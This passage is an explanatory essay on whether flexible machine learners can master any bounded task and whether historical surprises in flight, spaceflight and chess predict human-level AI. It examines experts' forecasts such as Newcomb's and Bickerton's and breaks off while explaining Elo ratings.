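# Whether a flexible learner can master any bounded task, and whether AI's past surprises predict human-level cognition

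## What exactly is being claimed?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), programs acquire an ability from data or practice instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its successes have encouraged two broad claims about how far the approach will go. The learner claim is that a flexible enough learning system can become better than the best people at any task with fixed limits and a clear score. The track-record argument is that powered flight, spaceflight and mastery of games such as chess and Go all came more easily than many experts expected, so machines with the full range of human mental abilities probably will too.

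People often make the two claims together, and each seems to support the other, but they are different kinds of claim. The learner claim is a general thesis about a technology, and a single bounded task that the learner could not master would refute it. The track-record argument is a forecast from past cases, so it depends on which cases it includes and what "easily" means.

### Learning noughts and crosses

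Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show every part of a learner. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* data set lists the 958 boards on which a game can end when X moves first. Each entry records the nine squares (X, O or blank) and a label for whether X won. The task is to predict the label from the squares.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Here it would take the nine squares as numbers, multiply them by weights, add up the results, and pass the sums through a simple non-linear function. It would repeat this through several layers to produce a single number *p*, an estimate of the probability that X won. With random weights, *p* is useless. Training improves it by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of labelled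 boards. A common choice of loss is −ln *p* for a board that X won and −ln(1 − *p*) for a board that X did not win. On a board that X won, the loss is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an output of 0.1. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss on a batch of boards, makes those changes, and repeats this thousands of times. Researchers call this procedure stochastic gradient descent.

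A flexible learner is a system of this kind that can fit very many input-output patterns. If the labels recorded whether O held the centre, the same network and procedure would fit that pattern instead.

Flexibility alone does not guarantee that a learner will generalise, meaning perform well on cases that were not in its training data. A lookup table that stores 700 of the boards with their labels makes no errors on those 700 but cannot classify the other 258. This is why researchers hold some cases back for testing. A network will pass that test if its weights have come to encode "three Xs along any of eight lines", but not if it has only memorised boards. Why large networks so often generalise is still partly an open question, as Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) told their machine-learning students in *Success is the only possible outcome*. The kind of learner matters even on this toy problem.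 According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a stripped-down decision-tree algorithm struggles with these boards while several other simple methods do well.

A network that can judge a finished board must still learn to choose moves. One way to teach it is imitation, in which the network is trained on positions from a strong player's games to output the moves that player chose. The loss then penalises every move that differs from the player's, including better ones.

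Reinforcement learning needs no example moves. The program plays, receives a score at the end (say 1 for a win and 0 otherwise), and moves that lead to higher scores become more likely. A simple version keeps an estimate *V* of the chance of winning from each position, starting at 0.5 for unfinished games, and after each move shifts the earlier estimate towards the later one:

*V*(before) ← *V*(before) + α [*V*(after) − *V*(before)]

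With a step size α of 0.1, the estimated value of a position one step before a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games, high values spread backwards from won positions to the earlier positions that lead to them. A table can hold all the estimates for noughts and crosses, but backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so a network has to supply the estimates and generalisation matters again. Reinforcement learning is so important to any claim about surpassing people because nothing in the update rule refers to a human player, and the opponent can be a copy of the program (self-play).

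### Bounded tasks and superhuman scores

AI courses commonly specify a task by its performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. The University of Washington (2024), for example, teaches this scheme with Pac-Man and an automated taxi. For the claim about flexible learners, it helps to divide a task slightly differently, into rules, observations, actions, score and duration. A task is bounded to the extent that somebody can write down all five in advance and the people concerned agree on the score. For noughts and crosses, all five can be written in a few sentences.

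| Task | Rules | Observations | Actions | Score | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Complete and fixed | The whole board | A finite list of legal moves | Win, draw or loss | One game |
| Medical image reading | Stable format; scanners and patients vary | One scan, perhaps some history | A label or an outlined region | Match with the confirmed diagnosis | Minutes |
| Driving | Traffic law, plus whatever other people do | Partial | Continuous steering and braking | Safety, speed, comfort, cost | One trip |
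| Running a company | Open; rivals and laws change | Partial, and partly a choice | Almost anything lawful | Profit, survival, reputation; owners and staff may disagree | No set end |

The first and third rows differ more than they appear to. The National University of Singapore's *Environment types* classifies chess without a clock as fully observable, discrete and static (the board does not change while a player thinks), and taxi driving as none of these. Medical image reading ranks high because the task is defined narrowly. Teaching slides from Hacettepe University score satellite image analysis only on correct categorisation, but score medical diagnosis on a healthy patient, low costs and the avoidance of lawsuits. Reading a scan is far more bounded than caring for the patient. A bounded task can be found within almost any job, but success at that task may not amount to success at the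 job.

A system is superhuman at a task if it performs better than the best people, on the task's own measure. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a scale by Morris and colleagues, on which a competent system outperforms more than half of people, an expert one more than 90%, a virtuoso one more than 99%, and a superhuman one everybody. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, rates as superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

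Taken literally, this definition makes the learner claim false. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, and many people play it perfectly, so no machine can do better against a perfect opponent. A machine might win more often against careless opponents, but that is a different measure. The claim therefore has to exempt tasks on which the best human performance cannot be improved. Tasks where one side's gain is not the other's loss, as in most of business, pose a harder problem. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear in such games, and its formal definition requires human experts to judge that the machine's strategy is not below average.

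Human-level cognition is the ability to do the whole range of mental work that people do, including learning new kinds of work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes superhuman general intelligence from superhuman performance in a few narrow domains, and predicts that the first machine with roughly median human intelligence will already be superhuman at many tasks. A machine could therefore have a long list of superhuman scores with or without human-level cognition.

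### The premises

The learner claim, spelled out, is that the following holds for every bounded task on which the best people leave room for improvement:

1. Some setting of the learner's parameters would outperform the best people on the task's score.
2. Enough data or practice is obtainable to single out such a setting.
3. A practical training procedure finds it, at a cost somebody can pay.
4. The performance carries over to situations outside the training data.
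5. Therefore the learner can become superhuman at the task.

Any of the first four claims can fail while the others hold. Ilya Sutskever reports a failure of the third in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, an otherwise very bullish essay from January 2015. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This task is clearly bounded, and a modest network with the right weights can compute the answer. Sutskever trained networks to do it for strings of 25 and 29 bits, but never succeeded with 31. He added that he was not claiming longer strings were impossible to learn.

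The track-record argument runs like this:

1. Experts judged flight, orbit and championship play at games such as chess and Go to be very hard or impossible.
2. These goals proved more tractable than the experts had judged.
3. Human-level cognition resembles these goals in whatever respects made the experts too pessimistic.
4. Therefore human-level cognition will probably prove more tractable than experts now judge.

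The first two premises are matters of historical record. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, which usually goes unstated. Even if all three are true, the conclusion is only probable, because the argument is inductive.

Either claim could be true without the other. Even if learners come to beat everyone at every bounded task, human-level cognition could still be as hard to achieve as the most pessimistic experts think if it is not a bounded task. It might not be one if it has no fixed list of situations, includes learning kinds of work that nobody has thought of yet, and is something people disagree about how to judge. The learner claim would be false if no flexible learner could master a handful of bounded tasks, perhaps including parity on long strings. But a machine could still reach human-level cognition early, possibly by a method other than fitting patterns to data, because it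 would only need to match people across their range.

The first claim supports the second only if human-level cognition is itself a bounded task or a large bundle of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) comes close to supplying this premise. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones, such as induction and associative memory, tests each, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. A sceptic would question whether the bundle contains everything that matters, above all the ability to take on work that the test designers did not anticipate.

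### "More tractable than we thought"

The phrase in the second premise can mean at least three things: AI reaches a goal that experts had said was impossible, reaches one sooner than they forecast, or reaches one by simpler means than they thought necessary.

A forecast by Alan Turing (1950) shows how these meanings differ. He proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Suppose a machine first did this in 2020, with a thousand times that storage. Turing would have been right that it was possible, but too optimistic about both the date and the storage required.

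Modern writers on AI mostly use the second meaning. Grey and Segerie (2025), for instance, warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Sutskever gives a good example of the third. For years researchers were sure that plain gradient descent could not train deep networks from random starting weights. By his account, much of the trouble was that they had set those weights too small, which is harmless in a shallow network but ruins a deep one.

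Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others. If an expert says that no aeroplane could ever fly, the first flight proves the expert wrong whether it happens a year or a century later. Such a case can support, at most, the claim that human-level cognition is possible, which anyone who takes the human brain to be a physical system already believes. Forecasting when it will arrive requires past cases in which experts gave dates. Success by simpler means than expected is ambiguous evidence, because it can suggest either that intelligence is easier to build than people thought or that the task needed less of it.

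### Where the claims come from

Sutskever presented a precursor of the learner claim to an audience in 2014 as the "Deep Learning Hypothesis", according to ashishtele's *The Future of AI* (2024), and explained the reasoning in his essay in early 2015. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people can recognise a face in about a tenth of a second. In that time, the brain can perform at most about ten steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. A ten-layer network also performs ten steps in sequence, so a large one with the right weights can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. The network need not be impossibly large, since the brain isn't.

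The argument's weakest step is equating one firing of a neuron with one layer of an artificial network. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Sutskever for assuming that artificial and biological neurons are computationally equivalent. He had conceded in the essay that real neurons might be much more powerful, and called the conclusion a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact. The objection may matter less than it seems, because even if each biological neuron does the work of a small network, which raises the number of layers, the brain still has time for only a few rounds of firing.

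The argument is more modest than the learner claim. It covers only tasks that take a fraction of a second, and it concludes that a network can match the best human performer, whereas the learner claim is that it can do better. It also supports only the first premise, that good weights exist. For the rest, Sutskever relied on experience. He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that if a model can represent a good solution, what remains is to get the data and train it. According to the essay, however, nobody can tell in advance whether a deep network will solve a given problem. The slides that Guerzhoy and Zhang adapted from his keep the confident version, that with a large enough network, labelled training set and hardware budget, "success is guaranteed". Unless somebody specifies beforehand what counts as "large enough", a believer can blame any failure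 on a network or data set that was too small.

Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business readers a looser rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. The rule is based on what a typical person can do, so it doesn't cover superhuman performance. Ng added that automating a task also requires enough data. A photo tagger, for example, might need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures.

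The closest modern relative of the learner claim sets no time limit on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Chess meets most of these criteria, while running a company meets almost none. The law is weaker than it appears, because any task AI never solves can be called impossible to solve. But unlike the one-second rule, it identifies the property a sceptic should examine, which is how easily a solution can be verified.

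Turing's 1950 paper discusses an earlier argument similar to the track-record argument. He collected predictions of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be to have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these predictions, and Turing suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He thought many of those machines' limits came merely from small storage. He compared the doubters to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. His reply removes one reason for doubt but gives no reason for confidence. His warning about samples also applies to optimists, because the track-record argument usually rests on fewer than a dozen famous successes, far fewer than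 the thousands of machines that misled the doubters.

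## What did experts say about flight and orbit, and where did their reasoning fail?

Lists of famous bad predictions usually leave out the forecasters' reasons. Without those reasons, readers can't tell a mistake in physics from a joke or a polite refusal to join a club, and the flight and spaceflight cases include all three. The lists are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the two historical premises of the track-record argument, that experts were pessimistic and that events proved them wrong.

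### Newcomb's geometry

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, made the most careful case against the aeroplane. His September 1901 magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, compares two machines of identical design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and so 8 times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much. Its engine has more than four times the power but less than eight, so power also fails to keep up with weight. Newcomb inferred that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry even one man would require a new metal or a new force.

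Newcomb returned to the argument in October 1903, after a full-sized flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. In the version in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb imagines a machine small enough for a watch-case that can carry a button round a room. When an inventor doubles every dimension, the new machine can lift two or three buttons, but never more than four. If the inventor keeps doubling, the machine eventually cannot lift itself.

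The geometry is correct. As boys, the Wright brothers had built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found, to their astonishment, that the big ones flew worse. But Newcomb's conclusion follows only if the large machine flies no faster than the small one. Lift grows with wing area and also with the square of speed:

lift ∝ (wing area) × (speed)²

If a design is enlarged *n* times, its weight grows as *n*³ while its wing area grows as *n*², so the machine stays up if (speed)² grows as *n*. A machine twice the size has to fly about 1.4 times as fast, and one a hundred times the size has to fly ten times as fast. The power needed per pound of aircraft rises in proportion to the speed, so the machine a hundred times the size also needs an engine with ten times the power per pound. Newcomb took this scaling for a limit on flight, when it only determined how powerful the engine had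 to be for its weight. His argument left out speed, even though he mentions in the same essay that a plane ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second.

Newcomb's argument also depended on the design staying the same. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could evade the law by changing the model in a way equivalent to joining many small machines. Newcomb agreed and restricted his law to machines of a single model, but asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand tiny flyers. Flight turned out not to require this. In 1901 he had described the ideal wing material as a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. Aluminium is close to light enough for such a sheet, but not stiff enough. The Wrights got the stiffness by bracing two cloth-covered wooden wings against each other with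 struts and wires, much as an engineer braces a bridge.

Newcomb also considered the wrong engines. He asked whether steel, cloth and wire could fly under electricity or steam, but Langley's machine, whose failure had prompted the essay, had a petrol engine, and so did the Wrights'. He thought any engine stoppage would be fatal, although Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in Germany without an engine before a crash killed him in 1896. There was already evidence against the watchmaker prediction when Newcomb published it. Five years earlier, in May 1896, a steam-powered model built by Langley, weighing more than twenty pounds, had flown over half a mile.

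Still, the lists treat him a little unfairly. He claimed to have shown that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances, and the Wrights' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered only 852 feet. It was 1911 before *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, in Scientific American, compared his claim with a flight that plainly refuted it. He also expected more from large airships than from aeroplanes, and airships did carry paying passengers across the Atlantic about a decade before aeroplanes offered a regular service.

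He barely revised his view, which is harder to excuse. In 1903, according to Today in Science History, he wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would let people fly between continents. In the 1906 book, more than two years after the Wrights' first flights, he called this only "not impossible". According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), he still did not share the public's impression in 1908 that flight had made great practical progress.

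Newcomb also rejected a version of the track-record argument, writing in 1901 that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was an unsound inference. He reminded readers that Congress had recently paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and that enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The scientists were right about the rain. Whether the inference is sound is a separate question from whether Newcomb was right about aeroplanes.

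### Kelvin and the newspapers

Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist in Britain, appears regularly on the lists, usually with a flat statement that heavier-than-air flight is impossible. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints a letter that Kelvin wrote on 8 December 1896 to Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with man-lifting kites and had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. The letter is good evidence of what a great physicist found plausible, but it gives no reasons for his view, so it can't show where his reasoning failed. Baden-Powell was meanwhile writing an article in which he predicted that aerial navigation would very probably be prominent in the next great war, as it was seventeen years later.

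The most extreme date on record comes from *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's machine fell into the river. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore manage it in one to ten million years. The Wrights managed it 69 days later. Every figure in the calculation is invented, including the assumption that engineers work a thousand times more slowly than evolution, and the tone is that of a humorous column. (Langley's pilot, the writer suggested, had worn a cork jacket to keep warm at altitude.)

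The editorial's one serious argument was that workshops never build a machine exactly as the mathematician calculated it, and that a flying machine would tolerate less error than any other kind. This was a reasonable worry about a machine that had to balance itself. The Wrights avoided the problem by giving the pilot enough control to correct errors in the air.

A second editorial followed on 10 December, after Langley's second failure. It advised him to stop wasting time and money on airships and return to more useful science (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine piece from the same year as the editorial, defended him on the grounds that no scientist succeeds in every experiment, least of all with a new flying machine.

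### The people building the machines

Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who took up flight in retirement, studied the same problem as Newcomb but found a different obstacle. *Chanute Experiments* records his conclusion that once somebody had a light enough motor, the main cause of failure would be instability in the air, and that progress would be rapid after that. To study stability, he then launched hundreds of weighted paper models and watched them glide, and later tried larger ones with muslin wings and wooden frames.

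Wilbur Wright reached much the same diagnosis in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a talk he gave to engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901. He said that builders had largely solved the problems of wings and power, and that balancing and steering remained. That same month, Newcomb told magazine readers that builders needed a new metal or a new force. Wright had already completed two seasons of glider trials, and the next two years showed that he was right.

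Wilbur Wright was much worse at predicting when people would fly. In a 1908 speech in Paris, which Aviation Quotations records, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He made the remark at the end of a bad season, when their glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers measured lift themselves in a home-made wind tunnel and got better numbers. They flew two years after his remark, so his private estimate was wrong by a factor of twenty-five, even though he gave the engineers an accurate account of what remained to be done at about the same time. The anecdote should be treated with some caution, because Wright was recalling a private remark seven years later at an award ceremony, where it made a good story.

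The optimists also made mistakes. Langley's full-sized machine was largely an enlargement of his models, and its structure was probably too weak, which is the danger Newcomb's law describes. Chanute used the same law in Popular Science Monthly (1904) to argue that aeroplanes would have to stay small and carry few passengers, and would never become commercial carriers.

By 1908 the debate was about whether airplanes were useful. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* traces a much-quoted line to a Manchester Guardian article of that year, whose writer admired the Wrights' engineering but could see no practical use for it. Airships cruised at around 650 feet, while the Wrights had reached only 20 feet, where anyone with a gun could easily hit them. This was a fair comparison of the two machines in 1908, but as a forecast it left out the improvement that American military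 observers at the same demonstration were already counting on.

### A rocket leaves its fuel behind

The errors about spaceflight are easier to check, because most of them turn on one equation.

In 1919 the American physicist Robert Goddard calculated how heavy a rocket would have to be at launch to send one pound beyond the pull of Earth. Gruntman, in *Robert H. Goddard Story*, explains that Goddard also proposed proving the feat by sending flash powder to the dark surface of the Moon and watching for the flash through a telescope. Newspapers focused on the Moon proposal. On 13 January 1920 an editorial writer at the New York Times wrote that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

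The writer conceded more than that line suggests. By Motherboard's account, the editorial allowed that Goddard's rocket might carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. According to a passage in *The NY Times debacle* (2008), the writer also accepted that a rocket might reach the Moon if it was moving fast enough when it left the air. But the writer denied that a rocket could keep accelerating in a vacuum, with nothing to push against. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and air only hinders it. The newspaper ran a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon and, as Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) notes, about 24 years after Goddard's death. Gruntman complains that the correction's wording suggests physicists settled the matter only after 1920.

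In 1926, A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor who had taught Ernest Rutherford, wrongly argued that escaping Earth was impossible. An object needs a speed of about 11.2 km/s to escape. At that speed, each gram carries a kinetic energy of ½*v*², or about 63,000 joules (15,000 calories). Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton could think of, yields about 1,500 calories per gram. He reasoned that, even with no cargo, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

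Both numbers are right. The hidden assumption is that the explosive has to make the trip. A rocket burns its fuel and throws it backwards, so most of the fuel never gets far, and its energy goes partly into the small remainder that does. To see how much, suppose a rocket of mass *m* expels a little exhaust of mass d*m* at speed *u*. Momentum is conserved, so the rocket gains a speed d*v* given by *m* d*v* = *u* d*m*. Adding up these gains over the whole burn, from starting mass *m*₀ to final mass *m*₁, gives the rocket equation:

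Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or equivalently *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*u*)

Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, and *m*₀/*m*₁ is the mass ratio. If all 1,500 calories per gram of Bickerton's explosive went into the motion of the exhaust, *u* would be about 3.5 km/s. Escape would then require a mass ratio of e^(11.2/3.5), or roughly 24, so an ideal rocket would need about 23 grams of explosive for each gram that escapes Earth. The 23 grams release some 34,000 calories, of which 15,000 go to the escaping gram and the rest goes into the exhaust.

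Real engines do somewhat worse, and real rockets also lose speed to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s in all. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the mass ratio is e^(9.4/3) = e^3.13, or about 23. Propellant must therefore make up about 96% of the rocket's mass at lift-off, leaving 4% for tanks, engines and cargo. If tanks and engines alone weigh a tenth as much as the full rocket, a single rocket cannot reach orbit, because even with no cargo its propellant supplies only 6.9 of the 9.4 km/s needed.

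Staging solves this by dropping empty tanks on the way. Suppose that the tanks and engines of each stage make up a tenth of that stage's own mass, and that the stages share the work equally:

| Number of stages | Speed gained per stage | Mass ratio per stage | Cargo as a share of lift-off mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 km/s | 23 | None; cannot reach orbit |
| 2 | 4.7 km/s | 4.8 | About 1.5% |
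| 3 | 3.1 km/s | 2.8 | About 2.2% |

A two-stage rocket weighing 100 tonnes burns 79 tonnes of propellant in its first stage, then drops about 9 tonnes of empty hardware. The second stage burns most of the remaining 12 tonnes as propellant and delivers about 1.5 tonnes of cargo. The total gain in speed is the same as before, but the second engine doesn't have to push the first stage's empty tanks.

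In 1941 J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, calculated that a rocket to the Moon and back would need a take-off weight of a million tons for each pound that returned, a ratio of about two billion to one. Apollo 11 weighed roughly 2,900 tonnes at take-off and brought back a capsule of about 5 tonnes, a ratio nearer 600 to one. The gap is so large because exhaust speed appears in an exponent in the formula for the mass ratio. Halving the speed squares the ratio, so 45,000 becomes two billion. A few pessimistic assumptions about engines and route are therefore enough to make a very large rocket seem impossible. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and spaceflight advocate, wrote an article about the matter in 1948, which Locus lists as "The Problem of Dr. Campbell".

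Richard Woolley dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" when he arrived in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal. He made no calculation, but argued that nobody would put up enough money and that spending the same sum on telescopes would teach people more. The first satellite went up 21 months later. Woolley was right that sending people into space would cost a great deal (Apollo came to about $25 billion), and he may well have been right about telescopes. But he did not foresee that two governments would pay for reasons that had little to do with astronomy.

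The theory of spaceflight was already in print when Bickerton declared escape from Earth's gravity impossible in 1926. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published the rocket equation in 1903. Goddard had patented a multi-stage rocket in 1914, and Hermann Oberth had set out the case for spaceflight in a German book in 1923.

### Nerve and imagination

Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion", as Design007 Magazine quotes him. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but lacks a vital one that no one has discovered yet.

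The chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) gives two examples of failed imagination. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies, but scientists later used the spectroscope to work it out from their light. Rutherford made fun of people who expected to harness atomic energy. He died in 1937, before anyone discovered uranium fission, and the first chain reaction ran five years after his death.

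Bickerton's error is a clear failure of nerve, since everything he needed was in print. Clarke puts Newcomb in the same class, arguing that earlier writers had already supplied the basic facts of aeronautics. That seems too harsh, because good figures for lift did not exist until the Wrights measured them, and no one had yet shown how to control a machine in the air. Newcomb's mistake was closer to the reverse of Comte's. He was so sure that flight needed a new discovery that he wrote at length about controlling the ether and reversing gravity, when known physics and better engineering were enough.

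The two kinds are hard to tell apart beforehand. Someone who insisted in 1901 that flight needed a new discovery would have sounded much like someone who insisted the same about atomic power, but only the second would have been right. Clarke's sympathy for bold forecasts did not make him a reliable forecaster. In an article for Caltech's magazine around 1970, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

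### Who was wrong, and about what

Sorted by the three meanings of "more tractable" (possible after all, sooner, or by simpler means), the cases divide up as follows.

| Forecaster | Experience of building such machines | Forecast | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 | None | No faith in it; no reasons given | Possible after all, at most |
| Newcomb, 1901–1906 | None | Needs a new metal or a new force | Simpler means |
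| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Gliders | Fifty years | Sooner |
| New York Times, October 1903 | None | One to ten million years | Sooner, if one counts a joke |
| New York Times, 1920 | None | No thrust in a vacuum | Possible after all |
| Bickerton, 1926 | None | Escape from Earth is impossible | Possible after all |
| Campbell, 1941 | None | A million tons per pound returned | Simpler means |
| Woolley, 1956 | None | Nobody will pay for it | Possible after all, at a high price |

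Every claim of impossibility here came from somebody who had never built the thing in question, though Newcomb and Kelvin had enormous authority in neighbouring fields. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights partly because important scientists had already explained in print why such flights could not happen. So the premise that "experts said it was impossible" is true of eminent scientists but mostly false of the people working on the problem, who tended to identify the right obstacle. This contrast is partly a selection effect, since people who think a machine is impossible seldom spend years trying to build one.

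Newcomb's case best supports the suspicion that experts overestimate what a goal requires. He named the ingredients he thought were missing, and the Wrights flew without them. But the table is very little help in forecasting dates. Only two entries contain one, and they are a newspaper joke and a private remark after a bad summer. The history of rocketry doesn't support "sooner" either. Tsiolkovsky had the equation in 1903, but the first satellite didn't reach orbit until 1957. Goddard, who understood the theory as well as anyone alive, launched 34 rockets with his team between 1926 and 1941, and the highest reached 2.6 kilometres.

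## Which game milestones came sooner than predicted, and which later?

Forecasts about games are easier to score than forecasts about flight because many include a year, and a public match against the champion usually shows whether they were right. Two founders of AI expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years before one did, while several well-informed people expected the same milestone in Go years or decades later than it came.

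### Chess

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the talk's three other ten-year forecasts, which were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

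Computers could barely play chess when Simon made his prediction. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that no program followed all the rules of chess until 1958. In 1965, two years before Simon's deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus lost to the program Mac Hack Six in 37 moves in 1967, but *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018) reports that his host said this showed only that Dreyfus was bad at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* notes that Simon admitted he had been off by a factor of four.

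David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), made several forecasts about computer chess, with very mixed results. According to the caption to Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*, the first came after a friendly game in 1968. The AI pioneer John McCarthy remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977. He won the bet in August 1978. In Creative Computing (1984), he rated the program he had played at about 1850, well below the 2200 that marks a master.

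His other early forecast was much bolder. In about 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was certain there would be one, as he said in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*.

As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Two years later the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose studies of chess masters had influenced the early programs, argued that a computer never would. He reasoned that a champion needs intuition, and that nobody can program intuition because it consists of judgements that nobody can make explicit. His argument assumes that a machine has to find good moves the way a champion does.

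At a press conference in January 1988, Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer could beat any grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

The best evidence of what specialists as a group believed comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would beat the world champion. The online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) summarises their answers. The median was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, leaving out those who said never. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994, and Levy said 2014.

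Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had twice won the computer chess championship, first predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. When he joined the online discussion in March 1993, he revised his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years trying to get his program to judge whether a lone pawn with no enemy pawns in its path would win the game or tie up every piece that defended it. A good player can usually tell, but his program could not, because the answer lay further ahead than it could search. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, earlier than either of Hyatt's estimates.

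In the history of flight, the people building the machines mostly identified the right obstacle, and outsiders were the ones who called flight impossible. Hyatt doesn't fit that pattern. He knew his own program's weaknesses better than anyone, but he seems to have overestimated how many of them a machine had to overcome before it could win. Others doubted the machine too. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that predictions strongly favoured Kasparov even just before the 1997 match.

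### Extrapolating the ratings

The forecasts that came closest relied on a graph of chess ratings. Under the Elo system, each player has a number, and the difference *D* between two players' numbers gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a constant the federation chooses. If *K* is 20, beating an equally rated player adds 10 points, while beating someone rated 400 points lower adds fewer than 2. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800 and Kasparov in 1997 at 2795.

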